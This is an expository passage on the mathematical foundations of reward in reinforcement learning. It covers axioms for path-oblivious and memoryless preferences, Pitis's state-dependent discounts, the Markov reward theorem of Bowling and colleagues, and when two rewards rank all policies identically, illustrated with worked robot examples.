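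The axiom implies additivity, so every step has a reward and the rewards add up. It also implies that two histories with the same start and the same end are equally good. If all states can be reached from some state s₀, it follows that there is a function φ of states such that the utility of any history is

φ(end) − φ(start).

To construct φ, we choose any value for φ(s₀). For each other state, we add the utility of any path from s₀ to that state. The choice of path doesn't matter, because all paths from s₀ to the same state have the same utility. φ is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so we can choose both its zero and its unit. The rewards are differences in φ, so adding a constant to φ doesn't change them, and we can choose only their unit.

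These rewards have the same form as potential shaping with γ = 1, with no other reward added. Shaping didn't change any comparison between the can-gathering robot's complete runs because they all finish at End. In a path-oblivious task, the comparisons come from differences in potential between the final states. The robot's owner isn't path-oblivious in the environment as we have drawn it, because a robot that collects six cans and one that breaks down both finish at End, and the owner isn't indifferent between them. If we split End into "home with six cans", "home with ten cans" and "broken down", the owner's preferences could satisfy the axiom. Whether a goal concerns only the result therefore depends partly on what the states record.

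### Which comparisons the axioms settle

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate the axioms with an agent that travels from s₀ to s₂ through either s₁ or ŝ₁, and then goes on to either s₃ or ŝ₃. Taken separately, the first leg is at least as good through ŝ₁ as through s₁, and the second leg is at least as good to ŝ₃ as to s₃. The utilities below are made up to show what each set of axioms allows for the four complete routes.

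| Route | Four axioms only | Memorylessness | Additivity | Path-obliviousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ŝ₁, then ŝ₃ | 12 | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| ŝ₁, then s₃ | 9 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
| s₁, then ŝ₃ | 7 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| s₁, then s₃ | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The four axioms alone allow any ordering of the routes. In the first column, the agent prefers to finish at ŝ₃ if it came through ŝ₁ and at s₃ if it came through s₁, so at s₂ it has to remember which of the two it came through.

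With memorylessness, ŝ₃ must be at least as good as s₃ after either first leg. But a route that is better on both legs can still be worth less than one that is worse on both. In this column, the first leg through ŝ₁ has a reward of 3 and a multiplier of 0.5, which halves the value of everything that follows. The first leg through s₁ has a reward of 2 and a multiplier of 1. The second leg is worth 10 to ŝ₃ and 8 to s₃, so the route through ŝ₁ to ŝ₃ is worth 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, and the route through s₁ to s₃ is worth 2 + 1 × 8 = 10.

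Under additivity this cannot happen. With both multipliers equal to 1, the route that is better on both legs scores 13 and the one that is worse on both scores 10. Additivity doesn't determine the order of the two mixed routes, which depends on which leg makes the bigger difference. Path-obliviousness determines that order too, because it requires the two ways to s₂ to be equally good. The choice at s₀ then makes no difference, and only the final state counts.

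### Koopmans, Sobel and the economics of time

Economists had studied similar conditions long before. Koopmans's *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) considers preferences over infinite consumption programmes and shows that a few simple postulates imply impatience for broad classes of them. The best-known postulate is *stationarity*, which resembles memorylessness. If two programmes begin with the same consumption, we can remove it and move the rest one period earlier without changing which programme is better. For example, someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 (HET Website, *The Koopmans Axiomatization*).

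Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repair some technical gaps in the theory, including an unintended implication that utility must be bounded. Their main conditions are that preferences are stationary and that trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what comes later. Together with conditions on continuity and the distant future, these give a discounted sum of utilities with a single discount factor between 0 and 1. The second condition makes one factor enough because, if the factor varied with consumption, today's and tomorrow's choices would change the weight of later periods, and what happened in those periods would affect the trade-off.

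In their theorem the discount factor is unique, and the utility of consumption is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. We can therefore add a constant to the utility of every period, which we couldn't do with Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's rewards. This works because Koopmans's programmes all last forever, so each of them gains the same amount.

Debreu, Fishburn, and Keeney and Raiffa derived additive utilities for outcomes with several components, but they assumed that any value of one component can go with any value of another. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh needed stronger axioms because, as they point out, trajectories do not allow every combination. For instance, the robot cannot collect at Near and then at Far, because collecting at Near ends the run.

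Another line of work replaced numerical rewards with preference relations. Mitten's *Preference Order Dynamic Programming* gave conditions under which solving a multi-stage decision problem stage by stage still finds a best sequence of decisions. Sobel's *Ordinal Dynamic Programming* (1975) extended this approach to problems without a last stage, both with and without randomness. Sobel showed that a best policy exists if and only if some *stationary* policy, one that uses the same rule at every step, is best. Numerical rewards are therefore not needed to justify looking for policies that depend only on the current state.

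### Preferences over states and policies

Silviu Pitis brought this tradition to reinforcement learning and reached a formula with multipliers three years before Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) has people compare *prospects*, which are pairs of a state and a policy to follow from there. A trajectory alone doesn't show what might have happened, so when a robot reaches Far safely, it isn't clear whether we should judge the result or the decision to risk a breakdown. Policies alone are also unsuitable, because which policy is preferable may depend on the state.

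Pitis assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or on earlier events. If they do, we can enlarge the states by sorting histories into groups, where two histories belong together if they end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of policies. This always works in principle, but even a small environment may need infinitely many groups. Besides the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Pitis adds three others:

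- *Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.* If two policies produce the same behaviour from a state, they are equally good there, even if they differ in situations that never arise.
- *Dynamic consistency.* Taking an action and then following policy Π is better than taking it and then following policy Ω exactly when Π is better than Ω once the agent has taken the action but does not yet know the result.
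- *Horizon continuity.* If an agent follows Π for n steps and then switches to another policy, its utility approaches that of following Π forever as n grows.

The conclusion is that each action a in a state s has a reward R(s, a) and a positive multiplier Γ(s, a) such that the utility of taking a and then following Π is

R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × the expected utility of following Π from the next state.

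The proof again applies the uniqueness of utility to two scores that rank the same things, which here are the agent's plans before and after it acts. It doesn't use horizon continuity, which matters only for runs that never end. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, later dropped the irrelevance axiom by defining a prospect as the random process that a policy produces.

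An example from the later paper shows what goes wrong without dynamic consistency. Each day an agent either works or plays. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two totals. Working forever is worth 3.00, playing for one day and then working forever is worth 3.20, and playing for two days first is worth 3.18. So the agent plans to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and postpones work again, so it ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00.

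Memorylessness fails here too. Starting work after one day of play is better than starting at once, but if we put a day of play before both plans, the order reverses.

Multipliers that vary from step to step do not cause this problem, because they depend on the step itself, not on how far away it is. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) cites Strotz's classic result that time-varying discount rates make people abandon plans they once thought best, even when they have learned nothing new. It also describes a recent theory by Stachurski and Zhang in which the discount factor depends on the state and only has to be below 1 on average in the long run.

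### The case against a fixed discount

Pitis argues that a single discount factor cannot represent every reasonable preference. In the main example, an agent walks along the side of a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. The table shows the utilities Pitis assigns to seven plans and the values we get if we try to reproduce them with γ = 0.9.

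| Plan | Assigned utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| High path forever | 50 | **−30** |
| Middle path forever | 0 | **−20** |
| From the middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| From the middle, walk one step, then jump down | 70 | 70 |
| From the top, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| From the top, walk one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |

Adding one step on the middle path before a plan worth 80 gives a plan worth 70, so the reward for that step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. On the high path, adding a step lowers the value from 70 to 60, so its reward is 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. If the agent repeats these steps forever, the middle path is worth −20 and the high path −30. Pitis assigned them 0 and 50, so the calculated values and their order are both wrong. Changing the discount factor doesn't correct the order, because the reward for the middle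 step exceeds that for the high step by 10(1 − γ), which is positive for any γ below 1.

Multipliers solve the problem. If a step on the high path has a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5, waiting before the two jumps is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying on the high path forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. A step on the middle path has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875, so waiting is worth 70 and staying forever is worth 0.

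The example proves that the axioms allow preferences that no fixed discount can represent with these three states. It doesn't show that anybody has such preferences, and Pitis defends them mainly on the grounds that nothing about them looks irrational. A designer could also avoid multipliers by giving rewards that already include them, as Bowling and colleagues do when the designer sees more than the agent. But that reward is Markov only if the state records the product of all the multipliers so far.

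If only the best policy matters, a fixed discount is good enough. Pitis shows that for every γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct best policy and the correct values for it, including the value of taking any one action first and behaving optimally afterwards. The rewards of −2 and −3 belong to this function for γ = 0.9. Under it, the agent correctly prefers to jump down as soon as possible. It makes mistakes only when comparing inferior plans, which is a drawback for an agent that never finds the best plan.

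Pitis also lets multipliers exceed 1, unlike Meyer and Epstein, who had derived similar formulas in economics. They assumed that every conceivable trajectory has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. Repeating a step with a multiplier above 1 before some valuable outcome would make the utility grow without limit, so they concluded that no multiplier can exceed 1. Pitis replies that some of these trajectories cannot occur, and that a chess program does not need to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move repeatedly.

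A change to the cliff example shows how this works. Suppose an agent that tries to stay on the high path slips down to the middle half of the time, and that the multiplier for trying is 1.2. If it jumps to the low path after slipping, which is worth 80, the utility U of its plan satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5 × U + 0.5 × 80),

so U = 182.5. The return would be infinite if the agent never slipped, but the probability of that is zero. What keeps U finite is that 1.2 × 0.5 is less than 1.

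### How the two theories differ

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh consider their approach simpler than Pitis's because it gets the multipliers from one added axiom rather than two axioms and an assumption, and because finite trajectories are easier to handle than pairs of states and policies. They also cover plain sums and potentials, which Pitis does not.

The multiplier in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's formula can depend on the next state, while the multiplier in Pitis's depends only on the current state and action. Memorylessness applies only to comparisons between futures made after the next state is known. Dynamic consistency applies before it is known, so it also preserves trade-offs between what the agent will do after a lucky transition and after an unlucky one. These trade-offs would change if lucky and unlucky transitions had different multipliers.

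Pitis's objection to trajectories has some merit, but it is weaker when the trajectory includes the agent's actions, because an owner who dislikes risky moves can then give them a lower reward even when they succeed. Pitis acknowledges that people have no obvious way to state preferences over prospects. A designer can show the owner two recorded runs and ask which is better, but few owners could judge a complete policy, which specifies what the robot would do in every situation.

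*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) later adapted the axioms. It uses dynamic consistency to derive a reward and a discount that depends on the state and action, but applies independence only to chance in the environment and not to an agent's own random choices. Pitis's proof relies on mixing policies at random, so with this restriction the formula needs an extra assumption to cover random policies.

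*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms In Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the results of Pitis, of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, and of Bowling and colleagues do not single out a constant discount factor. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat the discount factor as a fact about a person's preferences, while reinforcement learning researchers often choose it to keep returns finite and make their algorithms converge. A factor chosen for those reasons still affects which policy is best, as it did for the can-gathering robot.

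## The temporal indifference axiom and the Markov reward theorem

Memorylessness implies that every step has a reward and a multiplier. It concerns only how the owner ranks futures, so the proof determines the multiplier's size. Bowling and colleagues use a different fifth axiom, which includes the multiplier in its statement. They also explain how they interpret each phrase of Sutton's hypothesis, so that their result can count as an answer to it.

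### What the theorem assumes

In their setting, an agent repeatedly receives an observation and then takes an action, each from a finite set. A step is one observation and the action that follows it, and a history is a finite sequence of steps. Four assumptions give the hypothesis a precise meaning.

- *Goals.* A goal is a preference relation over lotteries of finite histories.
- *Policies.* One policy is at least as good as another in a given environment if there is some horizon N such that, at N and every longer horizon, its lottery over histories is at least as good as the other's.
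- *Sums.* Each kind of step t has a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Rewards rank policies by the same kind of comparison, applied to the expected discounted total of the first n steps.
- *"Well thought of".* Some choice of r and γ ranks policies exactly as the goal does.

The owner ranks histories, and the environment only determines which of them the robot can bring about. Bowling and colleagues support this choice with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. An agent whose goal is a ranking of experiences has to work out which policy leads to good ones. If the goal were a list of acceptable policies, as in one of the definitions Abel and colleagues considered, the agent could achieve it by carrying out a policy from the list and would have little left to compute.

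The drawback is that the owner must rank histories that can never happen, such as one in which the robot collects the small pile twice, even though collecting it ends the run.

A Markov reward here depends on the latest observation and action, and an observation may contain less information than the state. If the robot's camera produces the same observation for the big pile and the small one, the reward for collecting must be the same for both.

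### Comparing policies at every long horizon

Comparing policies lets one definition cover both tasks that end and tasks that never do. Suppose rewards are not discounted, and one policy earns 1 at every step while another earns 0.9 at every step plus a bonus of 50 at the start. The second policy has the higher total through step 499, and the totals are equal at step 500. After that, the first policy's total is always higher, so it is the better policy, even though both totals grow without limit.

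An owner can have complete preferences over lotteries and still be unable to rank two policies. For example, if one policy earns 1 and −1 in turn, its running total alternates between 1 and 0. If another earns 0.5 at the first step and nothing afterwards, its total stays at 0.5, so neither policy ever takes a permanent lead.

The comparison can also rank one policy strictly above another with the same return. Suppose γ = 0.9, and one policy receives a reward of 10 at the first step and nothing afterwards, while a second receives 1 at every step forever. Both have a return of 10. But after n steps the second policy's discounted total is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is below 10 for every finite n. The comparison therefore ranks the first policy strictly higher, while expected return ranks them equally.

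Bowling and colleagues present this as one simple way to handle endless runs and mention that Sobel and Pitis handle them differently. Abel, who worked on the theorem, later called this approach "just one choice" in the paper with Ho, which leaves the study of others to future work.

### Deriving the axiom

Suppose that putting a step t in front of two lotteries A and B multiplies the difference between them by γ(t):

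u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

We can turn a statement about multiples of differences into a statement about preferences, as we did with the small pile and the shed. We move each negative term to the other side of the equation and divide both sides by 1 + γ(t). Each side is then the expected utility of a lottery, so the equation becomes an axiom of indifference between the two lotteries.

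- *Temporal γ-indifference.* For every step t and all lotteries A and B, the owner is indifferent between 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B and 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A.

For example, suppose t is a move from Near, A is collecting the big pile at Far, and B is stopping with nothing. With γ(t) = 0.9, the two probabilities are 10/19 and 9/19. The first lottery gives a move followed by the big pile with probability 10/19, and otherwise nothing. The second gives the big pile without the move with probability 9/19, and otherwise a move followed by nothing. Their expected utilities, 10/19 × 9 and 9/19 × 10, are both about 4.74. The higher probability of the big pile in the first lottery exactly offsets its lower value after a move.

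The axiom is easier to judge when γ(t) = 1, because both probabilities are then one half. A fair coin decides between two histories, and we have to add a step t to the start of one of them. The axiom requires the owner to be indifferent to which one we choose. The step has an even chance of happening either way, so our choice only affects which history it delays. Suppose the step is a day of waiting, one history is a holiday and the other is a day of chores. An impatient person would rather delay the chores, so they violate the axiom with γ(t) = 1.

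### The theorem and its proof

The *Markov reward theorem* states that preferences over lotteries of finite histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if they have a vNM utility u for which u(ε) = 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

for every step t and history h. Applying the formula repeatedly to a history t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on gives

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)·r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)·r(t₃) + …

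The reward is unique up to positive scaling. This leaves much less freedom than potential shaping seemed to allow, because the owner's preferences here also cover runs that stop partway.

To prove that the axioms imply the formula, we choose the zero of u so that u(ε) = 0 and apply temporal γ-indifference with A = h and B = ε:

The agent is indifferent between 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·h) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · ε and 1/(1 + γ(t)) · t + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · h.

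Taking utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(t), we get u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)·u(h). Setting r(t) = u(t) gives the formula.

For the converse, suppose that the formula holds for every history. It then holds for every lottery, because averaging over histories leaves r(t) and γ(t) unchanged. Subtracting the formula for lottery B from the formula for lottery A cancels the rewards and gives the equation from which we derived the axiom.

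The 2023 conference version gives the argument for the converse only for single histories. It also states the formula as a definition of u, although the proof has to establish it.

The proof is short because the axiom is the formula restated as a choice between lotteries. The axiom is therefore a precise test of whether a goal has a Markov reward, but it gives little independent reason to expect that a goal will pass.

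### Discounted, episodic and average reward

The theorem doesn't require a particular kind of return. The owner's preferences determine γ(t) for each step, and the values of γ(t) determine the kind of return.

If γ(t) has the same value below 1 at every step, the result is the usual discounted return. Under the axiom, adding a step before two options can shrink or remove the difference in their utilities but cannot change its sign. This excludes hyperbolic discounting, in which impatience fades as delays get longer, because a long wait before both options can then reverse their ranking. Koopmans's stationarity also rules out such reversals.

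In an episodic task, the steps that end an episode have a discount factor of 0. In the can-gathering task, for example, the factor is 0.9 for moving and 0 for collecting. The factors multiply, so nothing after the first 0 affects the utility of the history, although Bowling and colleagues associate episodic tasks with a factor that is 0 infinitely often. An owner who wants the robot to do well in a thousand episodes, and not just in the first, needs a positive factor at the end of each one.

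If γ(t) = 1 at every step, the return is a plain sum. For tasks that never end, Bowling and colleagues prove that a policy with a higher long-run average reward per step is always better. In the proof, after enough steps, each policy's average so far stays within half the gap between the two long-run averages of its own long-run value, so the policy with the higher long-run average also has the larger total at every later horizon.

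If the averages are equal, the better policy has the higher *bias*, which is the total amount by which a policy's rewards exceed its long-run average. Suppose that two policies both earn 1 at every step, except that one of them earns 6 at the first step. Both average 1, but the policy with the early bonus is better because its bias is 5 and the other's is 0. The theorem therefore covers a finer ranking than average reward, although the two rankings agree whenever the averages differ.

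### Finding the reward and the discount factor

The proof also shows how to find the numbers. The reward for a step is the utility of taking it once. If we take the step twice, the formula gives u(t·t) = u(t) + γ(t)·u(t), so

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

A cleaning robot can take only two kinds of step, cleaning a room and bumping into the furniture. Its owner ranks five histories: doing nothing, cleaning one room, cleaning two rooms, bumping once, and bumping twice. Cleaning two rooms is the best and bumping twice is the worst. For each history, we find the probability of the worst at which a gamble between the worst and the best is exactly as good to the owner as that history. The history's utility is the probability found for doing nothing minus the probability found for that history, so doing nothing has utility 0.

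| History | Break-even probability of the worst | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Clean two rooms | 0 | 0.76 |
| Clean one room | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| Do nothing | 0.76 | 0 |
| Bump once | 0.92 | −0.16 |
| Bump twice | 1 | −0.24 |

Cleaning a room has a reward of 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.76/0.4 − 1 = 0.9. A bump has a reward of −0.16 and a discount factor of 0.24/0.16 − 1 = 0.5, so it halves the value of whatever comes after it. If the owner's preferences satisfy the axioms, these four numbers determine the owner's utility for every sequence of cleaning and bumping. The method does not check whether the preferences satisfy the axioms, because it uses only five histories and would turn almost any answers into rewards and discount factors.

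The method is sensitive to errors when the reward for a step is small. If each utility for cleaning could be wrong by up to 0.01, the discount factor could be anywhere from about 0.83 to 0.97. If the utilities were 0.04 and 0.076, the same errors would allow a discount factor anywhere from 0.32 to 1.87.

The method fails when u(t) = 0, because the utility of t·t is then also 0 whatever the discount factor is, and the formula divides 0 by 0. This case is common. The can-gathering robot gets a reward of 0 for moving, and in chess every move before the last has a reward of 0.

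The solution is to follow t with a different step k whose utility isn't 0. Then

γ(t) = [u(t·k) − u(t)]/u(k).

For moving to Far and collecting the big pile, this gives (9 − 0)/10 = 0.9. A suitable k exists unless the owner is indifferent among all histories, because if each individual step had utility 0, the theorem's formula would give every longer history utility 0 too.

The first version of the paper, from 2022, did follow each step with a fixed one, the best single step. This also fails if no step is better than doing nothing, as in a maze where every step earns −1, but the worst step would work there. That version also sorted all pairs of steps, so with N kinds of step, its running time grew at least as fast as N². The conference version sorts only the single and doubled steps, about 2N histories, and runs in time proportional to N log N. Using the same k for every t would avoid dividing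 by 0 and keep this speed, since it adds only N more histories.

The printed routine for finding the break-even probabilities also adjusts them in the wrong direction, and its first step can raise a probability from 1 to 1.5. Ordinary bisection works instead.

Bowling and colleagues call the algorithm efficient, and it is, relative to the number of kinds of step. With 100 observations and 4 actions there are 400 kinds, so the owner would have to make about 7,700 comparisons to sort the histories and about 5,600 more to find the break-even points to within 0.01. But a black-and-white camera with only 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible observations. So although the algorithm proves that preferences determine the reward, nobody could use it to collect those preferences for most real agents.

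### Comparison with memorylessness and additivity

Bowling and colleagues relate their temporal γ-indifference axiom to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's two axioms, memorylessness and additivity. They state that, for preferences that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any non-negative number, and to additivity if γ(t) = 1 for every step.

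The first equivalence needs a correction at γ(t) = 0. The two probabilities in the axiom are then 1 and 0, and it reduces to

t·A is indifferent to t·B, for all lotteries A and B.

After such a step, every continuation is equally good. Memorylessness requires an owner who prefers A to B to keep that preference after t, so any owner who is not indifferent among all lotteries violates it. The equivalence holds when γ(t) is positive, as the paper's proof assumes. It also holds when γ(t) can be 0 if we use the amended axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues, which allows a step to make all continuations equally good.

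The first version of the paper stated the equivalence for discount factors between 0 and 1, but memorylessness also allows multipliers above 1, such as the 1.05 for an owner who expects can prices to rise. The conference version removes the upper limit of 1 for this comparison but keeps it in the main theorem. The short proof above never uses the limit, so the theorem would hold without it and would then cover the multipliers above 1 that Pitis argued for.

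Additivity holds if γ(t) = 1 at every step, because utility is then a plain sum and an earlier history adds the same amount to both sides of any comparison between futures. For the converse, the printed proof derives only memorylessness from additivity, which shows that each step has some multiplier but not that the multiplier is 1. To prove that it is 1, we can reuse the bet that swaps a step between two branches of a coin toss, as in our earlier proof that m = 1.

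Memorylessness seems the better axiom for deciding whether a goal has a Markov reward, because people can ask themselves whether the past should affect how they rank possible futures. To judge the odds in temporal γ-indifference, they would first have to know γ(t), at least roughly. Temporal γ-indifference is more useful for specifying a particular kind of return. Shakerinava and colleagues, for instance, require the same γ for every step and obtain the standard discounted sum. They also obtain a version without continuity, in which each reward is a list of numbers in order of priority.

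### Subjective and objective goals

So far, the preferences have concerned what the agent itself observes. Bowling and colleagues call such preferences *subjective goals*. The agent can compute the reward from its latest observation and action, so nobody else has to supply it.

*Objective goals* belong to a designer, who has a separate stream of observations and may see more than the agent does. The theorem still applies, with the designer's observations replacing the agent's steps. If the designer sees the true state and the agent's action, the theorem gives a reward for each state and action, even if the agent cannot see the state.

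Bowling and colleagues have the designer send the agent rewards that already include the discounts, rather than a reward and a separate discount factor at each step, because a standard agent takes only one number. If every discount factor is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third step reaches the agent as 8.1.

Their definition of when a designer considers one policy at least as good as another mistakenly requires the first policy's total to be strictly larger, so no policy would be at least as good as itself. The definition for subjective goals allows ties, and the same wording works here.

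A designer's observations can also include a memory. No Markov reward defined only on Near and Far can represent the preferences of the owner who values the big pile only if the robot did not dawdle. If the observations also record whether the robot has dawdled, the owner's preferences can satisfy the fifth axiom. Abel and colleagues had proposed a similar idea in 2022, the *reward bundle*, a small machine that keeps track of the relevant part of the past.

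This makes the fifth axiom much weaker. If each observation contained the complete history so far, the history-dependent reward that the other four axioms guarantee would be a Markov reward. For objective goals, whether the axiom holds therefore depends as much on what the observations record as on the goal.

### Whether the theorem settles the hypothesis

"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" aims to specify completely what the hypothesis requires, rather than to affirm or refute it. Bowling and colleagues read the hypothesis as claiming that a reward exists for *any* preference relation, and in that form it is false. The preferences of the owner who dislikes dawdling satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but no Markov reward over the robot's own observations expresses them. The theorem identifies which goals rewards can express.

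The theorem is still useful because anyone who believes that some goal has no Markov reward can look for the assumption or axiom that the goal violates. Bowling and colleagues do this for Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, goals with hard constraints and risk-sensitive goals.

The theorem leaves open whether people's actual goals satisfy the axioms. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, among others, showed that human choices often depart from expected-utility theory. Bowling and colleagues answer that they study how to express goals, not how people pursue them, and that their result presumes that goals "can be rationally expressed". People can choose badly by their own standards, so their choices do not prove that their goals violate the axioms. But the presumption still needs an argument, because a critic of the reward hypothesis can deny it.

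Later work treats the theorem as a starting point. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the hypothesis is "axiomatically settled" on its own terms but argues that living things still challenge it. It distinguishes an organism's final goal, surviving long enough to reproduce, from the goals that serve it, such as keeping a steady temperature, and finds separate difficulties with each. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to distributions of returns. Abel and Ho describe this line of work as a way to handle goals such as keeping a total within a range.

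There is also a gap between the theorem, which is about lotteries over histories, and the hypothesis, which the four assumptions interpret as a claim about policies. Bowling and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards if and only if the five axioms do. The axioms are sufficient, because a utility that ranks all lotteries also ranks the ones that policies produce, but they are not necessary. Suppose an owner has circular preferences among histories of a single step, but ranks all lotteries over longer histories by expected return. This owner violates transitivity, yet a Markov reward still ranks every pair of policies correctly, because the comparison of policies does not depend on any finite number of short horizons.

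The fifth axiom assumes even more than is needed to compare policies, because it concerns preferences between lotteries that mix histories of different lengths. At any given horizon, two policies produce only histories of the same length. An owner's choices among policies therefore don't reveal all the preferences the theorem assumes, and different preferences over histories can lead to the same policy ordering.

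## Which rewards order all policies in the same way

Ranking only the policies in one environment gives less information than ranking every lottery over histories. But if two rewards rank all those policies the same way, their expected returns still differ only by a positive affine transformation, as with vNM utilities. The rewards themselves can differ much more, because a reward can be changed in many ways without changing any policy's expected return. The extra freedom of potential shaping comes from this.

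### Counting steps

The *occupancy measure* of a policy lists how often the policy takes each kind of step, with later steps counting less. The entry for a step is the probability that it is the first step of the run, plus γ times the probability that it is the second, plus γ² times the probability that it is the third, and so on. The entries for the can-gathering robot, with γ = 0.9, are as follows.

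| Step | Collect at once | Go far | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect at Near | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from Near, arrive at Far | 0 | 0.8 | 2.27 |
| Move from Near, break down | 0 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| Collect at Far | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Move from Far back to Near | 0 | 0 | 2.05 |
| Total | 1 | 1.72 | 4.89 |

A shuttling robot completes each round trip with probability 0.8, and the trip's two steps discount the next visit to Near by a factor of 0.81. Its discounted visits to Near therefore add up to 1 + 0.648 + 0.648² + …, or about 2.84, and 80% of the moves from Near succeed.

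We get a policy's expected return by multiplying each entry in its occupancy measure by the reward for that step and adding up the results. Going far gives 0.72 × 10 = 7.2, as before. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) write this as J(π) = η · R, where J(π) is the expected return of policy π, η is its occupancy measure and R is the list of rewards. The expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, which doesn't depend on the rewards.

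### Mixing policies

For any two policies, there is a policy whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs. The robot can toss a coin before it sets out and follow one policy or the other for the whole run. This requires remembering the result of the toss, but a policy that looks only at the current state can have the same occupancy measure. In each state, that policy takes each action with a probability equal to the action's share of the state's total occupancy in the averaged measure. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates the theorem behind this, which is in Martin Puterman's textbook.

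For example, averaging the occupancies of going far and shuttling gives 0.36 for collecting at Far and about 1.02 for moving back. The policy that has these occupancies always moves at Near and collects at Far with probability 0.36/1.38, or about 0.26. Its expected return is 3.6, halfway between 7.2 and 0.

Averaging the action probabilities instead produces the earlier policy that moves at Near and tosses a fair coin at Far. Its expected return is about 5.3, not 3.6, because a robot that tosses the coin at every visit may get another chance to collect after tails. Expected return is not linear in action probabilities when a run has several steps. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) therefore uses occupancy measures to turn a non-convex problem about policies into a linear program.

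*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the set of attainable measures as all weighted averages of the measures of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The robot has four deterministic policies, but two of them collect at Near and never reach Far, so they have the same measure. The attainable measures therefore form a triangle with collecting at once, going far and shuttling at its corners. Every other policy's expected return is a weighted average of the returns at these corners, which are 6, 7.2 and 0. (The paper's formula for recovering a policy from its measure has an extra factor of 1 − γ, so the probabilities it gives don't add up to 1.)

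### Expected returns are unique up to zero and unit

Suppose that rewards R₁ and R₂ rank all policies in the same order, and that the policies don't all tie. Write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under the two rewards. Let g be a best policy and w a worst one. For any policy π, there is a number p between 0 and 1 such that

J₂(π) = p·J₂(g) + (1 − p)·J₂(w).

Some policy has the occupancy measure that mixes those of g and w with weights p and 1 − p. Under R₂ this policy ties with π. The rankings agree, so it ties with π under R₁ too, and

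J₁(π) = p·J₁(g) + (1 − p)·J₁(w).

Eliminating p, as in the uniqueness proof for vNM utility, gives

J₁ = a·J₂ + b, with a greater than 0.

If all policies tie under both rewards, the two expected returns are constants and the formula holds trivially.

The robot's owner can use p as a break-even probability. The expected return of collecting at once is 6/7.2, or five sixths, of the way from that of shuttling to that of going far. Any reward that orders all policies in the same way must preserve this fraction, even if it changes all three expected returns.

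Skalse and Abate deduce this step from the linearity of expected return, but the argument also needs the mixed policies. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives an example. Values of 0, 1 and 2 rank three actions in the same order as values of 0, 1 and 4, so in a single-step task the two scales differ only in how they rank randomised policies. A coin toss between the worst action and the best one ties with the middle action on the first scale and beats it on the second.

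### A shorter proof for one step

When a run has only one step, we don't need occupancy measures. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider language models that receive a prompt x and give a response y. They score a model by averaging the reward r(x, y) over its responses to each prompt and adding up these averages for all prompts. If we make a new model by averaging two models' probabilities for every response, its score is the average of their scores. The rest of the argument then works as above, with response probabilities in place of occupancy measures.

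Whitfill and Slocum conclude that two rewards rank all models alike if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a greater than 0.

The added constant can differ between prompts without changing the ranking, because every model answers every prompt and so receives the same constants. This is the simplest form of potential shaping. The run ends after the response, where the potential is 0, so shaping adds −Φ(x) to the reward for every response to prompt x.

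Their proof doesn't extend to longer runs, where an action can affect which states the agent visits later. The robot that tosses a coin at Far is a counterexample to the proof's main step.

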